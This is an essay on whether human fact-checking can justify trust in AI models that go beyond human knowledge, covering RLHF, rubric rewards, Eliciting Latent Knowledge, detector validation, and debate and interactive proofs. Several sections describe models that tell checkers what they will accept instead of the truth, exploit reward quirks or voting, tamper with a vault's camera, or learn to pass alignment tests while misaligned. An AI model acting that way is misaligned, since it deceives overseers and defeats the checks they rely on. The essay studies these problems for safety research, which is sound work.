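# Can human fact-checking justify trust in AI models that go beyond human knowledge?

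## What human checking is asked to do

Human checking means using what people know to decide which of an AI model's outputs count as correct. This works fairly well for everyday questions, because the checker (the person, group or program that accepts or rejects an output) knows the answer or can look it up. Discoveries are harder to check. Suppose a language model proposes that a common blood-pressure drug slows a nerve disease through a mechanism no scientist had thought of. During training, the model's developers must decide whether to reward that answer, since training makes rewarded answers more likely. After training, they and the model's other users must decide whether to believe its next proposal. Can checks based only on present knowledge support either decision?

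### How human judgement enters training

A language model starts by learning to continue text from an enormous collection of it. In a second phase, developers use feedback to push the model towards outputs that "seem more helpful", as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, puts it. "Seem" is the right verb. The main technique is reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to one question, a checker gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey these methods. One they describe as widely used, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

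$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Say the model writes sixteen answers, and the checker gives four of them a 1 and the rest a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Whether an answer is true affects this calculation only through the checker's mark, so a wrong answer among the four gets the same +1.73 as a right one. If the drug proposal is correct and the checker rejects it, training makes the model less likely to propose it again.

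The simplest way to produce the marks is direct rating, in which a person reads the answers and scores them or picks the better of two. This check relies entirely on what the rater knows at the time. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, saw this limitation early. In *Supervising AI Growth*, Davey (2016) reports his example of a person who has not mastered chess, criticises a computer's move and later finds out that the computer was right.

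People cannot rate every answer, so developers collect a set of human preferences and fit a reward model to them, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A common method scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer raters prefer. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read. Training on human feedback, or RLHF, can use ratings from people or from a model that imitates them. In both cases the standard is the raters' own, including their blind spots. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that reward models tend to pick up. A model trained this way could also become a human simulator, which gives the answer its checker would believe, whether or not it is true.

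Written criteria, or rubrics, at least make the standard explicit. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong language model draft 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label them Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In one version of the method, a smaller model marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or unmet (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

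$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A short rubric for a question about the blood-pressure drug might have three items: the answer gives the approved use (Essential), lists the main side effects (Important) and avoids unsupported claims about other uses (Pitfall). The textbook answer scores 1. An answer that adds the new proposal loses the last item and scores 1.7/2.6, or about 0.65. The last item is reasonable because most such claims are false, but it also penalizes the new proposal, which is true.

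The results vary with how much the criteria owe to experts. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on rubrics from several sources, this time with a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. They then tested the model on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations graded by physicians' criteria. It scored 35.9% when the model that drafted the rubrics had seen a reference answer for each question, and 32.0% when it had not. Training with human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, and training with a judge that had no rubric gave 23.9%. Because the test also used physicians' criteria, these scores measure how close the model came to what physicians already look for and would not show an improvement on it.

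When a question has one definite answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with an answer key, and nobody has to read the reasoning. This can let bad reasoning through: *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematics which a plain right-or-wrong mark would accept. Somebody also has to produce the key. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* recounts how experts reviewed and tried out one another's questions for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at considerable expense. Even carefully made keys can contain errors. The drug proposal has no key or, worse, has one that contains the old answer.

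Automatic tests can still depend on human judgement. A computer can check whether a model's program passes its tests or whether a game ends in a win or a loss, but people may have written the tests, set the goals or chosen which outcome to observe, as Yang and colleagues point out. Even proof-checking software, among the strictest of these tests, cannot check whether the formal statement it accepts is the theorem anyone had in mind. The human contribution is harder to see in Math-Shepherd, a system in their survey that scores the separate steps of a mathematical argument without people marking them. A model continues the argument many times from a given step, and the step's reward is the fraction of continuations that reach a reference answer supplied by a person.

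Developers can also train a model without an answer key. In one method, the model answers the same question repeatedly, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Yang and colleagues report that this training can help at first and then collapse, as the model learns to exploit the voting. Agreement among a model's answers isn't independent evidence that they are right, so removing people from the process doesn't by itself solve the problem that their limits create.

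### A reward and a reason for trust

A check after training has a different purpose. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that evaluation is fundamentally prediction, because calling a system fit for its purpose means forecasting how it will perform outside the test. Universities use entrance examinations in the same way, to predict how applicants will do once admitted. The forecast can fail when the test differs from the later work, as it does for a model that makes discoveries. Examiners test such a model mostly on questions they can already answer, then want to rely on it for questions they can't.

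Using the same check for both jobs makes the forecast worse. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives an example. In it, 10% of the models that developers could train are aligned, meaning here that they pursue what their developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so out of 1,000 models, it passes 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developers save the test until the end and discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

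Suppose developers now reward models for passing the test during training. The post assumes that a slight change is enough to let a misaligned model pass, so training will tend to find that change. The chance that a passing model is aligned then falls back to about 10%, even though the test is the same. The post compares this to trying to give money to a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a phrase works quite well, but not if the phrase has been announced on a poster first, because anyone can look it up.

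The 50% is calculated from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about how training behaves, as the post acknowledges. The advantage of holding a test back can also be small. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%. One commenter adds that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case discarding a model and trying another method gains little. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, written in reply, argues against a blanket rule because some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful held back. Despite these objections, a good score on a check is still weaker evidence if the model was trained on that check.

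### Why checking is often easier than finding

The hope that people can supervise a model more capable than themselves rests on the everyday observation that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the rules, while checking a completed grid is trivial. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, makes a similar point about differential equations. Courses teach techniques for solving them without justifying the techniques, which does little harm because students can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. In such cases, the checker doesn't need to trust, or even know, the method that produced the answer.

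Mathematicians have a precise version of the question. Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a computer can find its answer efficiently, and in the class NP if a computer can efficiently check a proposed answer. Every problem in P is also in NP. Bonato's *The P vs NP problem* explains that nobody yet knows whether the two classes are the same, though most experts believe they differ.

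Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. The sudoku is a selected example, because it comes from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a computer program that stops, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. In one of Wei's more ordinary examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. In another, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Many medical claims are like the diet. If the model also says that the blood-pressure drug does no harm after twenty years of use, nobody can check that until people have taken the drug for twenty years.

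People can sometimes do the laborious part of checking beforehand. An answer key is work of this kind, as Wei notes, and so is a good set of tests for a program. Somebody must already have found the answer to write a key, but writing a test only requires stating a condition that the answer has to meet. Wei's example is the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Google's AlphaEvolve system has improved on known solutions to this sort of problem by rapidly guessing and checking. Nobody needs to know the best arrangement to measure a proposed one and see that it beats the last, though this doesn't show that no better one exists. Where people can state such a condition, they can verify results that none of them could have found. The drug proposal has no condition that a computer can check in a second.

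### Three situations

The phrase "hard to check" covers too many different kinds of task. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the split between easy and hard to dividing birds into ravens and everything else. One reader, commenting on the post, singles out tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of resources, and expects AI to take those over much sooner than the rest. For the question of trust, three situations need separate treatment.

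A claim is *hard to check* when people could verify it, but only with more time, money or expertise than the checker has. Christiano's chess example is a mild case, since an amateur who can't judge a stronger player's move in a few minutes might be able to in a few hours. The twenty-year drug study also counts, however impractical it is, because everyone knows what would settle the question. Help may be enough to check claims like these. Christiano suggested using a weaker AI system to help people evaluate a stronger one, and researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let a weaker checker supervise a more capable model.

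In other cases, a model produces a *checkable result* with *opaque reasons*, meaning that people can test the outcome but nobody can follow why it holds. For example, a model may design a protein to stick to a particular target in the body. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* describes a laboratory trial of 322 such designs, of which 35 stuck. The measurement does not depend on whether a chemist can explain the design, but it covers only what the laboratory tested, which did not include whether any of the proteins would help a patient. Without reasons to examine, confidence in the 35 also does not extend to an untested design.

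A claim lies *beyond present checks* when no existing method, instrument or concept can settle it, however much time and money the checker has. One example is a physical theory whose predictions differ from its rivals' only at energies far above those any accelerator can reach. Trust in such a claim has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's record on claims people could test, but it is uncertain how well that record predicts the model's accuracy on claims they can't.

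### Where the right answers come from

Models now match or outperform experts on some hard tests, including tests of checking itself. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers found 27% of the methodological errors that researchers had planted in reports of clinical trials. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California has since put 15 language models through the same exercise. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because nobody had told the reviewers to list every error and many may have stopped at the first fatal one. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the same model outdid the experts' own solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks.

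Rust's team could count the misses because other researchers had planted the errors. Every study of the question needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer that the researchers know from a source the checkers didn't have. Researchers who hide the answer from their judges can measure mistakes exactly, but only on questions that people could already answer. Questions that were still open when the judges considered them are closer to the real problem, but researchers have to wait for a proof, an experiment or the passage of time to reveal the answer.

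| Kind of evidence | Source of the ground truth | Did anyone know the answer when the checker judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | None needed: the conclusions follow from the assumptions | Does not apply |
| The record of how experts judged new science | Later knowledge | No |
| Audits of experts' answer keys | Re-examination | Experts could have known, but the key was wrong |
| Experiments with human judges | Answers withheld from the judges | Yes, the researchers |
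| Experiments with weaker models in the human's place | Correct labels withheld from the weaker model | Yes, the researchers |
| AI-written mathematics | Proof-checking software | Not for open problems |
| AI discoveries in natural science | Laboratory experiment | No |

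## Why passing human checks does not show that a model reports the truth

A model that correctly answers every question people can check may be reporting what it has worked out, or it may be predicting what its checkers will accept. Both methods give the same answers as long as the checkers are right, so a perfect score does not show which one the model is using. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) stated this worry as a specific problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. They ran no experiment and instead reasoned about what training could produce in an imaginary security system, so the strength of their argument depends on how well their assumptions apply to real models.

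### The diamond and the camera

The system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner watches through a camera but can't operate the machinery, because the sequences of actions that stop clever thieves are too complicated for a person to follow. A trained model, the predictor, uses the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

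Some sequences of actions produce a video that shows the diamond in place when it is gone. One might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might tamper with the camera. The search program ranks sequences by the video alone, so it rates these no lower than sequences that protect the diamond. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. The owner would be adding sensors to guard against the security system itself, and a capable enough system may find a plan that defeats them all.

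The predictor may already contain the missing fact. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a fake is on the pedestal, its calculations must account for the fake. Developers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful answer would be enough for people to reject a bad plan, even if nobody understood how the plan worked.

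The reporter needs training too, but people can supply correct answers only for cases that wouldn't fool them. For example, when a weak AI system runs the vault and people can follow all its actions, they can easily spot its attempts at tampering. Developers reward the reporter for correct answers in these easier cases and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

### Two reporters with the same score

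To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the owner each represent the world with a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which the probability of one depends on the values of others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The owner's network has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

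A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives the matching value in the owner's terms. A human simulator instead works out what the owner would conclude from watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens in the vault | What the owner would believe | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
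| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

Training contains only cases like the top two rows, because people can label only those. Both reporters get all of them right, so the labels don't favor either one. Christiano and colleagues write, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find," referring to the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors.

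A direct translator and a human simulator can also disagree without any tampering. Suppose the model's other calculations support the proposal that a blood-pressure drug slows a nerve disease, but present-day neurologists would doubt it. A direct translator would say that the drug works, while a simulator of those neurologists would say that it probably doesn't. Developers looking for discoveries would then get only current expert opinion from the simulator.

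Even a direct translator can be wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish honesty (giving the answer one thinks most probable) from truthfulness (giving the true answer). They prove that in suitable environments the two coincide once a system is capable enough and has enough information. Before that point, an honest model can report a mechanism that doesn't exist, so its honesty isn't enough to justify trusting its answers.

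### What happens when the checkers make mistakes

So far every label has been correct. Suppose instead that the owner labels 1,000 training videos and gets 20 wrong, always because a thief has used a mirror in the same way. The direct translator matches 980 labels. The human simulator can learn to predict the owner's mistakes and match all 1,000, so training now favours it. This happens only if the errors follow a pattern. If the owner presses the wrong button at random, neither reporter can predict the errors, so they favour neither.

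Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both results. They consider an idealised agent that gives the highest-scoring answers however its environment changes. If the checker makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent simulates the checker. If the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the training method doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

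The guarantee in the case of learnable mistakes is weaker for real models because it assumes an idealised agent. A model with limited capacity might learn what is true more easily than it learns the checkers' mistakes, even if this means a small loss on the mislabelled cases. Still, the result shows that systematic errors by checkers reward a model for learning those errors.

### Three remedies and how they could fail

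Christiano and colleagues test proposals with a game in which a "builder" suggests a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training produces a bad reporter. One such world is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely it is. They chose this standard because a method that works on today's models could fail on more capable ones with little warning. Because even an unlikely world counts, a counterexample doesn't show how often the method would fail.

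One proposal is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observer and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observer has not considered. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it. But training does not penalise another bad reporter, which checks for all one hundred weaknesses, reasoning as well as anyone could with human concepts, and so agrees with the operator. This reporter fails only when the vault's AI uses an attack that no human concept covers, such as an unknown effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

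The next proposal responds to the breaker's answer by expanding the set of concepts people understand. AI assistants could help people form hypotheses, run experiments and learn the relevant physics, so that the operator could stage and label attacks that had been beyond anyone's understanding. But gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs, even with AI assistance. Christiano and colleagues compare a future program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might take far more computation to train. If developers can use only a little more computation than the original system used, human understanding will fall short of the predictor's, and a bad reporter can reason with the best science people have reached. The counterexample depends on this limit, and developers who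 were willing to use much more computation, or to wait, could close more of the gap.

People can also look for contradictions between answers. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera in two nearly identical cases, clumsily in one and invisibly in the other. If the reporter mentions only the clumsy attempt, it is probably answering with what people could notice. To pass this check, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many cases, perhaps without being able to predict which ones people would compare. That could be harder than telling the truth. The breaker replies that several consistent stories may fit the same observations, so a reporter could learn to tell a false one. Christiano and colleagues call the breaker's argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check could still give the direct translator a decisive advantage.

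### Could the truth be easier to learn?

None of this shows that training will produce the human simulator. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, yet models often learn one that works on new examples. Which of these rules a model learns depends on its design, the training algorithm and any penalties the developers add. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible at first sight that the simplest training method would work, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

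More precisely, the optimistic reply is that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The direct translator needs to represent only how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human thought, including how people's concepts relate to one another and what people infer from a video. If training favours simple solutions, or if developers penalise complicated ones, training should produce the direct translator.

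Translation might not be simpler than simulating a human if the predictor is very large. The human model that the simulator needs stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translation can become longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or physical fields. For a large enough predictor, the translation could take longer to describe than how a person would answer. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't realistic, and the world's finite complexity limits how far anyone could extend it. But the problem may arise in a language model without such an extreme case, because the model has learned from an enormous quantity of human writing and already has much of what it would need to predict people's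 opinions.

A limit on computing time looks more promising than a limit on complexity. The simulator has to run inference through the human network to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The translator would lose this advantage if the training questions needed only easy inference, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of questions hard enough to preserve it. They are much more hopeful about this approach than about their earlier proposals.

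They also considered penalising a reporter that works with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews later proposals, describes how a bad reporter can still avoid this penalty. It can test whether it is attached to the expected predictor and give nonsense if it isn't. The reviewers argue that even a disguised version of this reporter can be simpler than a direct translator.

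In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method works in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Friedl and colleagues, writing in 2026, offer no solution. Their impossibility theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, and only for methods that look solely at what a model does. This is consistent with the earlier report, which turned to features of the reporter's computation because good behaviour in training could not distinguish the candidate reporters. Some researchers try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity for the same reason.

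*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another approach, in which developers train the model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. Unlike training with a single evaluator, this gives the model evidence about how answers should change as evaluation improves. When people later use the model, they ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. But developers have no ideal evaluator to train it with, so the method relies on the model correctly extending the trend past the best evaluator it has trained with. The model could instead continue to imitate that evaluator.

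### What a record of correct answers covers

People routinely trust those who have been right before, so it is worth working out how much a clean record shows. Suppose checkers examine 1,000 of a model's claims and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, and the claims were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

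If people check 1,000 claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. This assumes that they drew the claims at random from all the claims that the 0.3% limit covers, and that they judged each one correctly. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims and people can check only 9,000 of them. If a random sample of 1,000 from those 9,000 contains no errors, this suggests that fewer than about 27 of the 9,000 are wrong, but any number of the other 1,000 could be wrong. Checking more claims without finding an error would lower the limit for the 9,000, but it would still not limit the number of errors among the other 1,000.

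A clean record on checked claims is strong evidence that a model is not ignorant or careless, and those faults would probably affect its uncheckable claims too. But the record can't help distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Both would produce a clean record on questions that the checkers judge correctly, so someone who thought them equally likely before seeing the record should still think so afterwards.

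Yet people accept a great deal from human experts that they cannot check. Hardwig (1985) defended this as rational in *Epistemic Dependence*. He believed that relativity physics was correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that supported it. His reason was that he had good reasons to believe that experts had good reasons to believe it. He argued that someone who refused all such beliefs would end up with cruder and less reliable ones. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but then the patient depends on those doctors too.

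Hardwig's defence requires that the chain of people relying on one another end with somebody who has the evidence, and that the layman have good reason to think this person has carried out the necessary inquiry. Laymen know roughly what a physicist's inquiry involves and that rivals can criticise it. If a model makes a discovery that no person can follow, the chain ends at the model. To trust it on Hardwig's terms, people would need a reason to believe that its answer came from something like an inquiry and not from a prediction of what they would approve, and a record of approved answers does not provide that reason.

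Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had made the layman's trust too blind and looked for evidence a novice could use to choose between rival experts. He considered the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. In his approach, the novice judges the experts and leaves the disputed issue to them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later criticism of this line of research, agrees that settling the issue oneself is extremely unpromising, since the experts are assumed to know more.

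Goldman thought that track records might be the best of the five kinds of evidence. But a novice who can't answer questions in a field can't grade an expert's answers either. Goldman's solution was that novices may later be able to check a claim that they can't check now. In 2000, few people could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone whose predictions of this kind repeatedly turn out to be right must have some knowledge or method that others lack. Lucky guessing is an even less likely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine from tens of thousands.

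Suppose a model builds this kind of record by correctly predicting the results of twenty drug trials, each time against the expectations of the specialists who trained it. A model that simulated those specialists would have been wrong all twenty times. The record is therefore strong evidence that the model is not simulating them, which the 1,000 approved answers could not provide. Nobody has to understand how the model reached its predictions to use this evidence.

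A different simulator could still have produced it, one that predicts what people will believe once the trial is over. For a well-run trial, that usually means predicting the truth. Such a model would be reliable on drug trials and eclipses, which observations eventually settle. But on a claim that no future observation will settle, it could still give whatever answer people would find convincing. This is less of a problem for Goldman's human experts, because a novice can reasonably assume that an astronomer uses the same knowledge for eclipses as for questions that ordinary people will never be able to check. With a model, the dispute is about whether the same method produces both kinds of answer.

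### When most bold claims are false

Even a checker who is right much more often than wrong can end up accepting mostly false discoveries, because few bold claims are true to begin with. Say that a model proposes 1,000 of them and 5% are true. The checker accepts 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The accepted claims then include 45 of the 50 true ones and 190 of the 950 false ones, so 45 out of 235, or about 19%, are true. In general, with b for the share of claims that are true, t for the share of true claims accepted and f for the false positive rate, which is the share of false claims accepted:

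$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

In this example, a checker's acceptance raises the chance that a claim is true from 5% to 19%. But someone who acted on every accepted claim would still be wrong about four times out of five. For half the accepted claims to be true, the checker would have to accept fewer than about 5% of the false ones. These rates are illustrative, but experiments with human judges have measured real ones.

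Training can make the result worse even if the checker stays the same, because training rewards any answer the checker accepts, true or not. Over many rounds, the model will tend to make fewer false claims that the checker catches and more that it misses. If this raises the false positive rate from 20% to 40%, the checker accepts 380 false claims along with the 45 true ones, so only about 11% of accepted claims are true.

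Everyday use might give little sign of the change. Suppose that 80% of the model's ordinary answers are true and the checker's rates are the same:

| Share of claims that are true | Accepted claims that are true, false positive rate 20% | Accepted claims that are true, false positive rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (ordinary answers) | 95% | 90% |
| 5% (bold claims) | 19% | 11% |

People who used the model mainly for ordinary questions would still find that nine in ten accepted answers were correct, but their satisfaction would be poor evidence that its proposed discoveries were true.

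Having a second person check every accepted claim is an obvious improvement. If that person has the same rates and makes errors independently, about 40 true claims and 38 false ones pass both checks, and the proportion that are true rises from 19% to about 52%. Independence is doing most of the work. Goldman makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing, however many of them there are, and the same holds for less slavish followers if they are as likely to repeat the guru's false beliefs as his true ones. In his notation, where X(H) means that X believes a claim H, a second believer Y adds support only if:

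$$P(Y(H) \mid X(H), H) > P(Y(H) \mid X(H), \text{not } H)$$

Specialists who learned from the same textbooks may come close to failing this condition on the claims that contradict those textbooks. An AI checker trained on the first checker's judgements may do the same. Suppose the second checker accepts 90% of the true claims that got past the first, but also 80% of the false ones, because the two share most of their blind spots. The proportion of accepted claims that are true then rises only from 19% to about 21%, and the second check rejects four or five of the 45 true discoveries.

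## When a weak checker can verify a stronger system: results from theory

The checkers in the previous calculations could only accept or reject a claim. A checker who can also ask questions may do much better, even against somebody who knows far more and is trying to cheat. Computer scientists have studied such exchanges, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier questions the prover before deciding. Theorems about these proofs are the strongest theoretical reason to think that people could supervise a model more capable than themselves.

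### Catching a liar with random questions

A colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a man tells her that one is red and the other green. To test him, she tosses a coin in secret, swaps the balls behind her back if it lands heads, shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical he has to guess, so his chance of surviving k rounds is

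$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

That is about 1 in 1,000 after ten rounds and 1 in a million after twenty. The woman still can't see the difference, but she has excellent evidence that there is one. However, the test shows only that he can tell the balls apart, which is slightly narrower than what he told her. He would also pass with two red balls if one of them had a scratch.

Random checks also work on calculations that are too long to repeat. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices), each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing this by the school method takes about a billion multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original tables in turn, multiplies it separately by the model's answer, and compares the two results. This takes a few million steps. A wrong answer has at most a one-half chance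 of passing, so checking with twenty random columns again reduces the risk to one in a million.

The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that, with this kind of questioning, an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even one that would take an astronomical time to solve. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the proof turns the whole computation into algebra, so every step needs an exact definition, and a step such as "ask a person whether this clause is fair" has none. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, and human judgement is a black box in this sense.

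### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A second AI system gets around this obstacle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers lie below some limit. Take 100 as the limit. The true count is 25, and Alice says 26. Nobody asks the judge to count. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a wrong half, and Alice has to split that one:

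| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice splits it | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 1 in 88–93, 2 in 94–99 | 94–99 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 0 in 94–96, 2 in 97–99 | 97–99 |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 in 97–98, 1 in 99 | 99 |

Alice now has to claim that 99 is prime. The judge sees that it is 9 × 11, and Bob wins. This dispute took six splits, and one about the primes below a trillion would need only about forty. If Alice had given the true total and split it correctly each time, Bob would never have found a false figure to dispute.

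Debates in ordinary language should work the same way. Suppose Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob replies that Bali is better. Alice can object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think is decisive, not every argument about the two places.

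Irving and colleagues prove a general version for exact problems. Let H be the judge's rule, which outputs 1 if Alice should win on question q, let the x's be Alice's statements and the y's Bob's. Alice can force a win if

$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall y_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, she can choose a first statement, and then a new one after each of Bob's replies, so that the judge ends up on her side whatever Bob says. If she makes one statement and Bob makes none, the judge is checking a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku, and debate covers only NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

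The theorem assumes that the judge applies an efficient rule without error and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with human judges an analogy. Whether real debates favour the truth depends, they write, on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question, and later researchers have run trials with people to answer it.

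### Can an honest debater find the flaw?

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power could hide a problem. A real honest debater will lose if refuting a lie takes vastly more work than telling it. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by requiring that the honest side can always win with a practical (polynomial) amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

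In the simplest debate protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. Even for a contract with thousands of clauses, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the contract's length. The debaters rely on what they have learned about how people judge such things, without consulting anyone.

People disagree, so another version treats each human answer as partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one as badly designed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study has a clear flaw, say 75%. Bob can accept her estimate or stop the debate. If he stops it, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

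This version works only if small changes in the human answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. Formally, if no answer's probability shifts by more than ε, the probability of the final conclusion must not shift by more than Kε. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the work. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one disputed step takes roughly 20 million answers. The proof is meant to show that a fixed number is enough, and a practical version would need a far smaller one.

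These guarantees apply when a person with unlimited patience could have checked all of Alice's reasoning. They help with claims that are hard to check, but not with claims beyond present checks, which have no such reasoning for Bob to search.

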